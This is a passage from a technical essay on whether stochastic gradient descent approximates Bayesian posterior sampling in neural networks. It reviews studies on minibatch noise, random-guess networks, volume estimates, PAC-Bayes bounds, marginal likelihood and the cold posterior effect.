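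But a model that stays in one valley would behave in the same way. Lower noise reduces the fluctuations up the valley walls, which lowers the average loss, as in the river valley of Liu and colleagues. Another result even favours this explanation. When Zhou and colleagues increased the batch size by a given factor, the loss curves ended on the same trajectory regardless of when they made the change, as one would expect if the steep directions adjust quickly to the current noise. If early noise had locked the models into different valleys, the timing should have affected where the curves ended, unless those valleys were equally good. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't fully explain why the curves converge.

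The finding is useful even if the valleys never equilibrate. Starting with small batches and enlarging them late reached nearly the same final loss as using the largest batches throughout, and used about a quarter of the tokens.

The same study describes how training can avoid sharp regions without reaching equilibrium. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature, after preconditioning. The largest curvatures started high and fell sharply early in training, and raising the learning rate too soon caused spikes in the loss. A high learning rate can therefore exclude the sharpest valleys within a few steps. This effect depends only on the direction of largest curvature, whereas the marginal likelihood depends on the volume across all directions.

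### Opposing staircases

The Bayesian posterior and a training run can both progress from simple solutions to complex ones. The posterior moves to regions with a better fit and a larger λ as the dataset grows, whereas a training run changes over time while the dataset stays fixed. Levine poses the relation between the two as an open problem, "Opposing staircases", and proposes starting with deep linear networks, where exact formulas exist for both.

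Training such a network breaks the task into independent patterns, or modes, each with a strength s. In a network of two matrices with suitably balanced small starting weights, the learned strength a of a mode follows

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

in suitable units of time. It stays near zero for a while, then rises quickly to s. From a = 0.001, a mode of strength 1 is half learned at t = 3.5 and one of strength 0.5 at t = 6.2. When the modes are far enough apart, the loss falls in steps, with plateaus near saddle points where the network has learned only the strongest modes.

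The posterior acquires the same modes in the same order as the number of examples n grows, but it does so by trading fit against complexity. Suppose that each mode adds 5 to λ and that the outputs contain noise of variance 1. Learning a mode then lowers nL by about ns²/2 and raises λ log n by 5 log n. By this estimate, the posterior favours learning the mode of strength 1 from about 36 examples and the mode of strength 0.5 from about 215. The number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/s², while the training time grows roughly as 1/s, so similar stages don't show that a training run has reached the posterior. The equation for a contains no noise, so T = 0 and the run doesn't sample from anything.

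Levine asks whether λ rises in steps as the loss falls in steps. The usual definition of λ fails at a saddle, because the loss falls in some directions and the volume of nearby parameters with a loss below the saddle's doesn't shrink to zero. One candidate definition uses the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below, and takes λ to be the exponent with which this volume shrinks as ε goes to zero. The task is to find a suitable definition, compute λ for deep linear networks, and prove or refute that it rises at each step. As a first check, Levine suggests running the existing estimator of λ along a simulated training run in which the loss falls in steps.

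In grokking, by contrast, λ falls while the training loss hardly changes. The two patterns are compatible. A network may first move to a solution with a larger λ because it fits better, and later to a simpler one that fits equally well.

Levine thinks the problem matters for AI safety because two networks can fit the same training data by different mechanisms and behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Held-out tests from the training distribution can't distinguish mechanisms that give the same outputs on that distribution, so predicting how a deployed system will behave requires knowing which mechanism training produces.

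## Do trained networks match samples from the Bayesian posterior?

One can test the hypothesis without a theory of the noise by training many networks, drawing many samples from the posterior and comparing the two sets. Sampling the posterior is hard because the barriers between valleys of the loss obstruct a sampler as well as an optimiser. The earliest comparisons avoided this problem by replacing the network with an approximation whose posterior is easy to sample, or by using a training set so small that random guesses could fit it.

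### How often does SGD find each function?

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared functions instead of parameters. They chose 100 test images and counted two networks as the same function if their labels matched on all 100. With two possible labels per image, there are 2¹⁰⁰ functions, or about 10³⁰. For each function, they wanted the probability that training produces it and its posterior probability.

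In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to separate odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images. To estimate how likely SGD was to find each function, Mingard and colleagues trained a million copies of the network from independent random starts. They stopped each copy at the end of the first epoch in which it classified every training image correctly, and counted how often each function appeared.

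Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process for the posterior. The outputs of an infinitely wide network with random weights have a joint Gaussian distribution on any set of inputs, and the architecture determines the covariances. With squared loss, conditioning this distribution on the training labels takes only linear algebra, so each draw from the posterior is independent and there is no mixing time. They drew a million samples and rounded each output to one of the two labels.

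The two methods had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.70% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's. A few tens of them accounted for 90% of each. For most of these functions, the two probabilities differed by less than a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Correlations were also strong, though often weaker than this, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, a recurrent network on film reviews and several variants of SGD. Agreement improved as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

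Much of the agreement between SGD and the Gaussian process on a few dozen functions out of 10³⁰ could come from both methods tending to misclassify the same few images. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images are roughly independent, so the error rates on the 100 images nearly determine the probability of every function. Suppose that both methods always classify 96 images correctly, and that the Gaussian process misclassifies each of the other four with probability 0.40 and SGD with probability 0.47. The average errors are then 1.6% and 1.88%, as in the experiment. All the probability falls on the same 16 functions, and the two methods' probabilities for any of them differ by less than a factor of two.

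The two methods differed greatly on a harder version of the task, in which 20% of the training labels were random. The functions that both methods found still held 99.3% of the posterior's probability, but only 24.3% of the optimiser's. About three-quarters of the trained networks therefore computed functions that never appeared in the posterior sample. Their average test error was 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the Gaussian process.

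The optimiser's settings also matter, although the posterior doesn't depend on them. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, the test error rose from 1.13% to 2.67% as the batch size increased from 32 to 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at batch size 512 reduced the error to 2.14% and made the probabilities of the most common functions very similar to those at batch size 128. These two runs have the same ratio of learning rate to batch size, which sets the temperature in the simplest theory of SGD. With squared loss, however, larger batches led to better results, so temperature alone can't explain the pattern.

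The Gaussian process also only approximates the network's own posterior. It describes infinitely wide layers, whose features don't adapt to the data, and cross-entropy loss requires a further approximation. Mingard and colleagues chose wide layers to keep the error small. They acknowledge that Wenzel and colleagues, who sampled networks of finite width by Monte Carlo, found larger differences from SGD.

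### Agreement without a stationary distribution

Even perfect agreement would not show that an optimiser has reached a stationary distribution. For example, a model might have two parameters, a and b, each with an independent standard Gaussian prior, and one training example that requires a + b = 1. Gradient descent starts from a random draw from the prior and changes a and b by equal amounts, so a − b keeps its initial value, which is Gaussian with variance 2. In the posterior, a − b has the same distribution, because it is independent of a + b under the prior. The trained parameters are therefore exact posterior samples, although training has no noise and each run stops at the first solution it reaches.

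The same holds for any linear model with a Gaussian prior, as long as training starts from the prior. Very wide networks trained by gradient descent with tiny steps also behave like a linear model, known as the neural tangent kernel, but its posterior differs from that of the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues drew ten million samples from each and found that the functions in the tangent kernel's samples made up 77.5% of the Gaussian process's probability.

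For ordinary networks, they explain the agreement by basins of attraction. A function's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which training leads to it, and the function's volume is the prior mass of the parameters that compute it. If volumes differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude, SGD will favour the same functions as the posterior even if basin sizes follow volumes only loosely. The experiment with random labels fits this explanation, since posterior probabilities differed less between functions and the match with training was much weaker.

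Mingard and colleagues compare this to the evolution of RNA molecules. The most common shapes in nature are roughly those that random sequences produce most often, because evolution reaches them first. Training that stops at the first perfect fit is more like this process than like a sampler in equilibrium. In that case the posterior would predict which functions training finds, but no temperature would be involved.

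### Drawing networks at random until one fits

Random guessing repeatedly draws all of a finite network's weights from the prior and keeps the network only if it classifies every training example correctly. The networks it keeps are exact, independent samples from the posterior for a likelihood that is 1 when there are no training errors and 0 otherwise. The method can require a huge number of guesses. For example, a function that labels inputs at random fits 32 two-class examples with probability 2⁻³², about one in four billion.

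In 2023, Chiang, Ni and colleagues reported in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* that guessing weights at random until they fit the training set reaches test accuracy comparable to SGD's when there are few training examples. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 parameters, on pairs of image classes with between 2 and 32 training examples. Fitting the training set did not guarantee this accuracy, because the same network could fit it and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that solutions which generalise well occupy a much larger volume of weight space than solutions which don't.

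The similarity held only between networks with about the same training loss, measured after normalising the weights. In a presentation of the work, Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD performs much better than guessing when the losses aren't matched, because most guessed networks have higher losses.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the similarity to the starting weights. They produced 2,000 networks with each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When the weights started anywhere between −1 and 1, as in the original experiments, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guessing. With the usual, smaller starting weights, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%. Guessing didn't improve, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network leaves its classifications unchanged.

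Large starting weights produce large outputs, so the cross-entropy loss and its gradient are almost zero once every training image is on the right side of the decision boundary. SGD then stops making progress while some images are still close to the boundary. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the data, and the networks' test accuracy improved in almost all cases.

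The comparison isn't entirely fair to the posterior, because guessing and SGD use different energies. Guessing accepts any network that classifies the images correctly, however narrow the margin, whereas SGD reduces the cross-entropy loss for 60 epochs, which moves the decision boundary away from the images. A posterior based on cross-entropy would also favour wide margins. But the difference in loss doesn't explain the whole gap. After a single epoch, SGD's normalised losses were similar to those of the guessed networks, and at equal loss SGD still had higher test accuracy.

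The effect of width is harder to reconcile with posterior sampling. Wider networks improved SGD's accuracy but hardly changed the accuracy of guessed networks or the probability that a guess fits the data. Greater depth reduced the accuracy of guessed networks and either reduced SGD's accuracy or left it unchanged, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture.

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, reached a different conclusion about depth in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network. They proved that guessing generalises better as depth increases, but not as width increases. So the effect of depth seems to depend on the task, and neither result establishes what happens in a large network.

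### Does the gap close with more data?

Sixteen images are too few to determine much, and theory suggests that random guesses improve quickly as the data grow. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) proves that, with enough data, networks that fit the training set but generalise badly make up a small share of all those that fit. The core of such an argument is short. Let p be the prior probability that a random network computes the target function exactly. A network with an error rate of at least ε fits n independent examples with probability at most e^(−εn), so the badly generalising networks that fit have an average prior mass of at most e^(−εn). All the networks that fit have a mass of at least p. The probability that a successful guess generalises badly is therefore, on average over training sets, at most

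e^(−εn) / p

With p = 10⁻¹⁰ and ε = 0.05, this bound exceeds 1 at 400 examples, so it gives no information. At 600 examples it is below 0.1%. The bound applies to posterior samples, not to SGD, but it suggests that results from 16 or 32 examples may not carry over to larger training sets.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested this with up to 600 training images in ten classes, far too many to fit by guessing. Their networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 parameters, each equal to +1 or −1, so the number of solutions is finite. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, from statistical physics, to estimate how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm takes a random walk through the networks, flipping a few weights at a time. The more often it has visited a combination, the less likely it is to accept a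 move there. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the strength of this penalty for each combination gives the estimated number of networks that have it. The longest runs took 645 hours.

A network sampled at random from those with no training errors would almost certainly have the most common test accuracy in that group. The results for the smallest network on handwritten digits were as follows.

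| training images | random sampling | SGD | full-batch gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

SGD beat random sampling by 17 to 27 percentage points with 30 images and by 7 to 12 with 600, across three architectures and two datasets. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that the volumes set by the architecture matter more as the amount of data grows.

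The lead might not disappear with more data. Most of the decline occurred between 30 and 300 images, and SGD's lead grew slightly in three of the six cases between 300 and 600. A lead in percentage points also tends to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. In the table, random sampling makes 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On pictures of clothing, that ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

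Full-batch gradient descent has no minibatch noise, yet it did better than SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The advantage over random sampling in these networks therefore comes from following the gradient, not from the noise that would make SGD a sampler. Pakman and colleagues trained the networks with a variant of Adam adapted to binary weights, so the result may not apply to plain SGD with continuous weights.

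In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used continuous weights in networks with up to a million parameters, and estimated volumes with molecular dynamics, which moves the weights as if they were particles. At low training loss, the networks that occupy the most volume generally did as well as or better than those trained by SGD. This advantage was larger in narrow networks and, according to Pakman and colleagues, disappeared in one example when the network was wide enough. Pakman and colleagues see these results as support for the volume hypothesis, and attribute the contrast with Peleg and Hein's results to the larger training sets. But where random samples do better than SGD, SGD isn't matching the posterior either.

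Grokking is an extreme case, because training stays for a long time at solutions that fit the data but don't generalise. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* argues that gradient-based optimisers "cool" these networks too fast and trap them at such solutions, like a liquid that turns to glass. High-volume solutions had a much larger advantage than in the earlier experiments. An experimental optimiser based on Wang–Landau sampling eliminated the delay before generalisation and found solutions that generalise despite large weights.

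### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Language models are too large for guessing or Wang–Landau sampling, but researchers can estimate the volume around a single trained network. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) defines this volume as the prior probability of a neighbourhood in which the network's behaviour hardly changes, where the prior is the distribution of the initial weights. The neighbourhood contains every point reachable in a straight line from the trained weights without the average KL divergence between the original and new outputs exceeding a cutoff, usually 0.01.

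The volume is estimated by picking random directions and searching along each for the distance r at which the KL divergence reaches the cutoff. With d parameters and a flat prior, the volume is proportional to the average of r^d over all directions. The estimate is correct on average but almost always much too small, because rare directions with very large r dominate the average.

Suppose the neighbourhood is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with radius 10 along half the axes and 0.1 along the other half. Its volume equals that of a ball with radius 1. But a random direction has a component along every short axis, so the distance r to the boundary is typically only about 0.14, and a volume estimate based on that distance is too small by a factor of 10⁸⁵⁰.

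Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by favouring flatter axes when they choose directions, using Adam's running averages of squared gradients to identify those axes. Since a positive quantity rarely exceeds its average by a large factor, a larger estimate is almost certainly better. The adjustment raised the estimates considerably, though nobody knows how close they are to the true volume.

For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, a random draw from the starting distribution has an estimated probability of 1 in 10^(3.6×10⁸) of landing in the neighbourhood of the trained weights. This is about 39 bits per parameter. Storing a weight at full precision takes 32 bits, so either the estimate is still much too small or the trained weights lie far out in the tails of the starting distribution.

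The volume shrank steadily during language-model training. Scherlis and Belrose also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters. They had trained one, the "poisoned" network, to fit its training data but perform badly on a separate set of images. Its volume was larger than the other network's until about 30,000 steps into training, but smaller by the end.

When Scherlis and Belrose varied the cutoff, the volume grew roughly as the cutoff to the power d/2, as it would if every direction had curvature. This appears to contradict the much lower learning coefficients that other researchers have measured in language models. They suggest that the difference comes from using the KL divergence instead of the training loss, or from the Gaussian prior. The method may also be responsible. A random direction nearly always has a component along some curved directions, so the distance r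 to the cutoff grows as the square root of the cutoff, and r^d grows as its d/2 power, even if many directions are flat.

None of these measurements shows how often training reaches a given neighbourhood. The poisoned network had a different training objective, so the comparison links volume with generalisation but not with SGD's choice between solutions of the same problem. Scherlis and Belrose think real training probably does not sample from the posterior, because mixing takes too long and SGD's noise gives the wrong distribution within a valley. They find it more plausible that training chooses between valleys in proportion to their volume. To test this, they propose measuring the set of starting points that lead to a given trained behaviour and comparing its size with the volume of the solution.

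### Degenerate minima in one and two dimensions

When a model has only one or two parameters, one can calculate the posterior exactly and run SGD as many times as needed. Guillaume Corlouer's *degeneracies are sticky for sgd* compares SGD's final distribution with the posterior on losses whose minima have different degrees of degeneracy, at the low temperature that corresponds to a large dataset. The two distributions sometimes differed, depending on the learning rate, how degenerate the minimum was and the number of degenerate directions.

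A one-parameter loss illustrates why. Let

L(w) = (w + 1)⁴ (w − 1)²

Both minima have zero loss. The one at −1 is degenerate, with λ = 1/4, while the one at 1 has ordinary curvature and λ = 1/2. With a uniform prior between −2 and 2, the posterior favours the degenerate minimum by about 29 to 1 for 10,000 examples and 91 to 1 for a million.

The barrier between the two minima peaks at w = 1/3, so gradient descent from a uniformly random start reaches the degenerate minimum in 58% of runs. These odds are only 1.4 to 1, and they don't depend on the amount of data. Noise could change them only by carrying the parameter over the barrier. In Corlouer's models, the covariance of SGD's noise is proportional to the Hessian near a critical point, so the noise fades as SGD approaches either minimum, and it fades faster near the degenerate one.

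The degenerate minimum also takes far longer to reach. With a learning rate of 0.001, reducing the distance to it from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 309,000 steps, compared with 72 for the other minimum. In two dimensions, Corlouer found that SGD tends to leave a partly degenerate set of minima along its non-degenerate directions, and that it gets stuck if every direction is degenerate. So SGD can stay at degenerate points for a long time, but this doesn't mean it visits them in proportion to their posterior probability.

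In their 2018 work on energy and entropy, Zhang and colleagues found that SGD favoured volume more strongly than Langevin dynamics did. On an image task and a linear network, SGD reached minima with higher entropy, meaning lower average log-curvature, than either Langevin dynamics or noiseless gradient descent. If the Langevin runs had reached equilibrium, this would mean that SGD overweights volume relative to the Gibbs distribution. Otherwise, the result might only reflect how fast each method moves.

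### Training speed and marginal likelihood

As in the coin example, the marginal likelihood is a product of successive predictions, so its logarithm is a sum:

log p(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all earlier examples)

A model that predicts the next example well after seeing only a few therefore has a high marginal likelihood. Learning from few examples is a kind of training speed, and *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) uses this connection to estimate the marginal likelihood from losses recorded during gradient descent.

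For each i, we draw a parameter θᵢ from the posterior given the first i − 1 examples and record the log-likelihood it gives to example i. The expected sum of these log-likelihoods is at most log p(D), because the average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average. For the coin of unknown bias, after six heads and four tails, the expected sum is −9.19, while log p(D) is −7.75. Drawing several parameters at each step and averaging their likelihoods before taking the logarithm narrows the gap.

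For linear models, gradient descent from a random start can supply the posterior samples, as in the example with a + b = 1, but this isn't guaranteed for neural networks. In a single pass through the data, the sum of the losses on new examples measures how well SGD itself predicts the dataset, and this sum need not equal the marginal likelihood. On later passes the network has already seen every example, so the losses no longer measure how well it predicts new data. Lyle therefore treats the sum for neural networks as an analogous estimator of performance and uses it to rank architectures.

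To test whether gradient descent itself favours models with a higher marginal likelihood, Lyle trains several models while also learning the weights of a linear combination of their outputs. Under certain conditions, training speed predicts which models get the larger weights. The thesis extends the test to combinations of deep networks trained on pictures of clothing.

A small calculation shows how a model's learning speed can affect its weight in a combination of models. Two models learn to output 1, and their outputs at time t are 1 − e^(−2t) and 1 − e^(−t). Both end with a perfect fit, but the first learns twice as fast. The combination weights start at zero and follow gradient descent on half the squared error of the combined output. The faster model contributes more while the error is large, and the weights stop changing once the error is gone, so the faster model ends with a weight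 of about 0.60 and the slower one with about 0.40.

In a Bayesian average, the weights would be proportional to the marginal likelihoods. If one model predicted each of 10,000 examples better by 0.01 in log-probability, the odds in its favour would be e¹⁰⁰ to 1. Gradient descent may therefore rank the models in the same order as the marginal likelihood but give them very different weights from the posterior's. The test also compares models inside a combination, so it does not show how often a single network ends up in each valley.

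### Has anyone sampled a large network's posterior?

Comparing SGD directly with the posterior of a realistic network requires samples from that posterior. Izmailov and colleagues tried to obtain them in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives the parameters momentum, follows a long trajectory with exact gradients, and then accepts or rejects the end point so that numerical errors don't distort the distribution.

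Izmailov and colleagues checked their chains with R̂, a statistic that compares the variance of all chains pooled with the average variance within each chain. A value near 1 means that the chains cover similar ranges. R̂ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted test probabilities on colour photographs and 98% on film reviews. For the weights, most R̂ values were small but some were very large, and they acknowledge that the chains don't mix perfectly in weight space.

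Sceptics argue that these chains haven't sampled the posterior. Regions of weight space with very different volumes can produce similar predictions, so chains could agree in their predictions while spending too little time in the largest valleys, which are likely to contain the simplest solutions.

Large values of R̂ for the weights don't prove this by themselves, because swapping hidden units creates many copies of each solution, and chains in different copies have different weights even if each chain has the right distribution of functions. Frequent jumps between valleys aren't a problem either, because the accept-or-reject step keeps the posterior stationary and the jumps bring the time spent in each valley closer to the correct share. The danger is too few jumps, which R̂ can miss because it compares the chains only with one another. If one valley held 99% of the posterior and no chain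 reached it, R̂ could still be 1. The diagnostics can't rule this out, but the critics haven't shown that it happened.

Recent work has mostly stopped trying to sample the whole posterior. *From Global to Local* (2025) notes that global sampling of neural networks has no theoretical guarantees, and recommends studying the posterior near a given solution instead. On its benchmark, samplers such as SGLD recovered non-trivial local information. *Guiding Posterior Exploration with Optimizer-Derived Geometry* (2026) still describes efficiently exploring posteriors with many modes as a major challenge. One proposed remedy is to train several networks with an ordinary optimiser and start a separate chain from each.

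Even these chains can be hard to move. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) tried two samplers on 30 classification datasets, starting each from an ensemble of trained networks. One was a version of stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and an extensive search found no settings that let it move without making the predictions worse. The other improved the average log-probability of test data by 0.07% to 0.42%, depending on model and dataset size.

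Starting the chains from trained networks is reasonable for improving predictions, but it makes the samples unsuitable for testing which valleys SGD tends to end up in and why. If ten chains start in the ten valleys that SGD found and none of them leaves, the samples will come from those same ten valleys whatever the posterior is. Hennick and De Baerdemacker's comparison has the same weakness.

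## Do regions of high marginal likelihood generalise well?

Sampling perfectly from the posterior would help only if the regions the optimiser favoured contained networks that predict new data well. A theorem gives a generalisation guarantee for regions of high marginal likelihood, but a solution with higher marginal likelihood than another can still have higher test error.

### A guarantee that depends on regional weight

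PAC-Bayes bounds ("probably approximately correct") limit the test error of a randomised predictor, which draws its parameters from some distribution ρ. They depend on how well ρ fits the training data and on how far ρ is from the prior. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, start from a bound by Olivier Catoni that is lowest when ρ minimises the left-hand side of

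n × (mean training loss under ρ) + KL(ρ, prior) = KL(ρ, posterior) − log p(D)

The equality holds when the loss is the negative log-likelihood. The posterior therefore has the best bound, which depends on the data only through the marginal likelihood. If the loss on every example lies between 0 and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, the expected test loss is at most

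b/(1 − e^(−b)) × [1 − (δ p(D))^(1/n)]

With two classes, 10,000 examples, b = 4 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.042 if −log p(D) is 100 and 0.39 if it is 1,000. Both are below the loss of 0.69 from guessing. With random labels, p(D) averages 2^(−10,000) over all possible labellings. At that value the bound is about 2.0, which is worse than guessing.

Catoni's bound holds for every ρ at once, including the posterior restricted to a region A. For that choice of ρ, the left-hand side equals −log Z(A), where Z(A) is the regional weight. A sampler confined to one region therefore has a better guarantee when that region has more weight, even if the training data determined which region it reached.

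The guarantee covers the average over posterior samples, so an individual network can do worse. The loss must also be bounded, which the negative log-likelihood usually isn't. Germain and colleagues extend the theory to some unbounded losses, but their bound includes a constant that doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. A similar constant, b²/2, appears in a simpler bound for bounded losses. In that bound, multiplying the mean loss by √n instead of n removes the constant. This corresponds to sampling at a relative temperature τ of √n, or 100 for 10,000 examples.

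An upper bound also can't show which of two solutions is better. Lotfi and colleagues point out that the tightest PAC-Bayes bounds come from compressing networks severely, which makes the networks predict less well.

### Random labels and the best batch size

In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith and Le (2017) used the marginal likelihood to explain why a model that can memorise random labels still generalises when trained on true ones. They trained a logistic regression with 785 parameters on 800 images of handwritten zeros and ones. With weak regularisation, it fitted both random and true labels perfectly.

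Smith and Le then varied the regularisation strength, which sets the width of the prior, and estimated the marginal likelihood by the Laplace approximation. With random labels, the estimate was always lower than that of a model that guesses. With true labels, it exceeded the guessing model's at intermediate strengths and peaked at the strength that gave the lowest test loss.

Smith and Le argued that minibatch noise leads SGD to minima with a high marginal likelihood. Too little noise should favour deep minima over broad ones, and too much should favour broad minima over deep ones, so some batch size should be best. In a network with 800 hidden units, trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, test accuracy did peak at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size was proportional to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude, and to the number of training examples from about 20,000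 upwards.

Both rules keep τ constant. The dependence on dataset size is more informative, because the temperature T = ηc/(2B) doesn't contain n. If T alone determined test accuracy, the best batch size would be the same for every dataset size. However, every run in that comparison lasted 10,000 steps, so runs on larger datasets used each example fewer times, which may itself have favoured larger batches.

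Smith and Le didn't compute the marginal likelihood of any neural network, so it remains an inference that noise improves test accuracy by favouring regions of high marginal likelihood. Their main network experiments also had no weight decay, and so no proper prior. When they added it, the difference in test accuracy between small-batch and full-batch training shrank considerably.

### A vague prior

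A low marginal likelihood doesn't have to mean poor predictions. Suppose that ten measurements of an unknown quantity have a mean of 1, and each has Gaussian noise of variance 1. The prior on the quantity is a Gaussian centred on 0 with standard deviation s. Apart from a constant,

log p(D) = −½ log(1 + 10s²) − 5/(1 + 10s²)

| s | marginal likelihood, relative to s = 1 | prediction for the next measurement |
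|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 ± 1.04 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 1.00 ± 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.017 | 1.00 ± 1.05 |

Widening the prior from s = 10 to s = 100 divides the marginal likelihood by ten but changes the predicted mean by only 0.001. With 1,000 such quantities, each with its own ten measurements, the marginal likelihood would fall by a factor of about 10⁹⁹⁸, but the predictions would be just as good.

This is a serious problem when comparing models with different priors, but less so when comparing regions within one model. If two valleys lie well inside the range of the prior, widening the prior reduces the weight of both by nearly the same factor, so the odds between them hardly change.

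### Early predictions count as much as late ones

Lotfi and colleagues make a broader objection. The marginal likelihood is a product of successive predictions, so a model's first prediction, made from the prior alone, counts as much as its last. But test performance depends only on how well the model predicts after it has seen all the training data.

They illustrate this with a curve made of sines and cosines up to the ninth frequency. One model includes all nine frequencies, and a simpler one only the first three. The nine-frequency model predicted new points better from about 50 examples onwards, but the marginal likelihood favoured the simpler one until there were 297 examples. Giving the nine-frequency model a prior that favours smaller coefficients at higher frequencies made it predict well with both few and many examples.

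The same delay can arise between regions of one network. By Watanabe's formula, the free energy is roughly nL + λ log n, where L is the lowest loss in the region. The expected loss on the next example is the increase in free energy when n rises by one, which is about L + λ/n. In the earlier example, region A has λ = 30, while region B has λ = 10 and a loss 0.001 higher. A predicts better once 20/n falls below 0.001, at 20,000 examples, but the posterior favours B until about 250,000. Between those two points, a perfect posterior sampler would almost always choose B even though A predicts better.

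The extra loss is small here, less than 0.001 per example. The delay also depends on the prior matching the task poorly. If the true parameters were drawn from the prior, datasets that produce such a misleading posterior would be extremely rare, and no method would have a lower average log-loss than averaging predictions over the posterior.

As a remedy, Lotfi and colleagues propose the conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the early predictions. Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, replies that this measure can also favour the worse model when data are limited, and that even a large dataset can be limited in this sense. He argues that a prior that conflicts with the data matters less as examples accumulate, but a model's inability to represent the source of the data limits it permanently. If the model with the better prior represents the source less well, any score that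 averages over the learning curve can mislead, although the measures agree with unlimited data.

### Networks and random features

Lotfi and colleagues also compared the marginal likelihood with test accuracy across 25 convolutional and residual networks on small colour photographs. With a narrow prior, architectures with a higher marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate. As the prior widened, the correlation turned negative, although the prior's width hardly affected accuracy. Fitting a separate prior width for each layer made the correlation positive again.

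These numbers come from the Laplace approximation, which accounts for only one minimum and penalises every additional parameter heavily. Part of the negative correlation may therefore reflect errors in the approximation. The experiment also ranks whole architectures, so it doesn't show that a valley with higher marginal likelihood would generalise worse than another valley in the same network.

In *Gibbs-based Information Criteria and the Over-Parameterized Regime*, Chen, Wornell and Bu (2024) studied a simpler model, a network with a fixed random first layer and trainable output weights. The posterior over these weights is exactly Gaussian, so no approximation is needed. With 200 training examples, the test error peaked when the network had 200 trainable weights, just enough to fit the data perfectly, and then fell below its earlier values as the network grew. This pattern is known as double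 descent.

The marginal likelihood had no such peak. Both measures favoured very large networks, but they differed at intermediate sizes, by an amount that depended on the prior. Chen and colleagues trace the mismatch to the penalties in the two measures. The marginal likelihood penalises the KL divergence from prior to posterior, whereas the test error's penalty is its gap from the training error, which depends on how much the learned weights vary with the choice of training set.

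### The cold posterior effect

In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues found that, for an image classifier and a classifier of film reviews, averaging over posterior samples at T = 1 gave worse predictions than a single network trained by SGD. Sampling at temperatures well below 1 improved the predictions. This cold posterior effect is unexpected if the prior and the model are right, because averaging at T = 1 should then give the best predictions.

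Data augmentation partly explains why a lower temperature helps. Researchers often train image classifiers on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image, but the usual likelihood counts each image only once. The copies contain extra information about how to classify, so the likelihood undercounts the evidence, and a lower temperature compensates. Izmailov and colleagues found that the benefit of a lower temperature largely disappeared when they turned augmentation off.

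Curated labels could have a similar effect. Laurence Aitchison has argued that the makers of standard datasets tend to keep only images whose class is clear. Suppose they keep an image only if five people independently give it the same label, and each person chooses that label with probability p. All five choose it with probability p⁵, so the correct likelihood for the retained images counts each label five times. With the prior unchanged, this is the same as using a temperature of 1/5.

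The prior may also be poorly chosen. Wenzel and colleagues showed that a network drawn from the usual Gaussian prior tends to assign most images to a single class. A lower temperature gives the data more influence relative to such a prior. These explanations are compatible, and their importance probably differs between tasks, so there is no reason to expect one temperature to be best for all networks.

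For regression with Gaussian noise, raising the likelihood to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, has the same effect on the posterior as multiplying the assumed noise variance by T. Choosing a temperature therefore amounts to estimating the noise. More recently, Kenyon Ng and colleagues treated the temperature as an extra parameter and estimated it from the training data instead of trying many values.

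This equivalence also applies to the random-feature experiment. Chen and colleagues generated data with a noise variance of 0.1, but their model assumed 0.0025 because larger values made sampling unstable. Since the width of their prior depends on the same number, they were in effect sampling at T = 1/40. Their marginal likelihood therefore penalised errors 40 times as heavily as it would have with the true noise variance, which may have contributed to the mismatch.

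### Sampling at controlled temperatures

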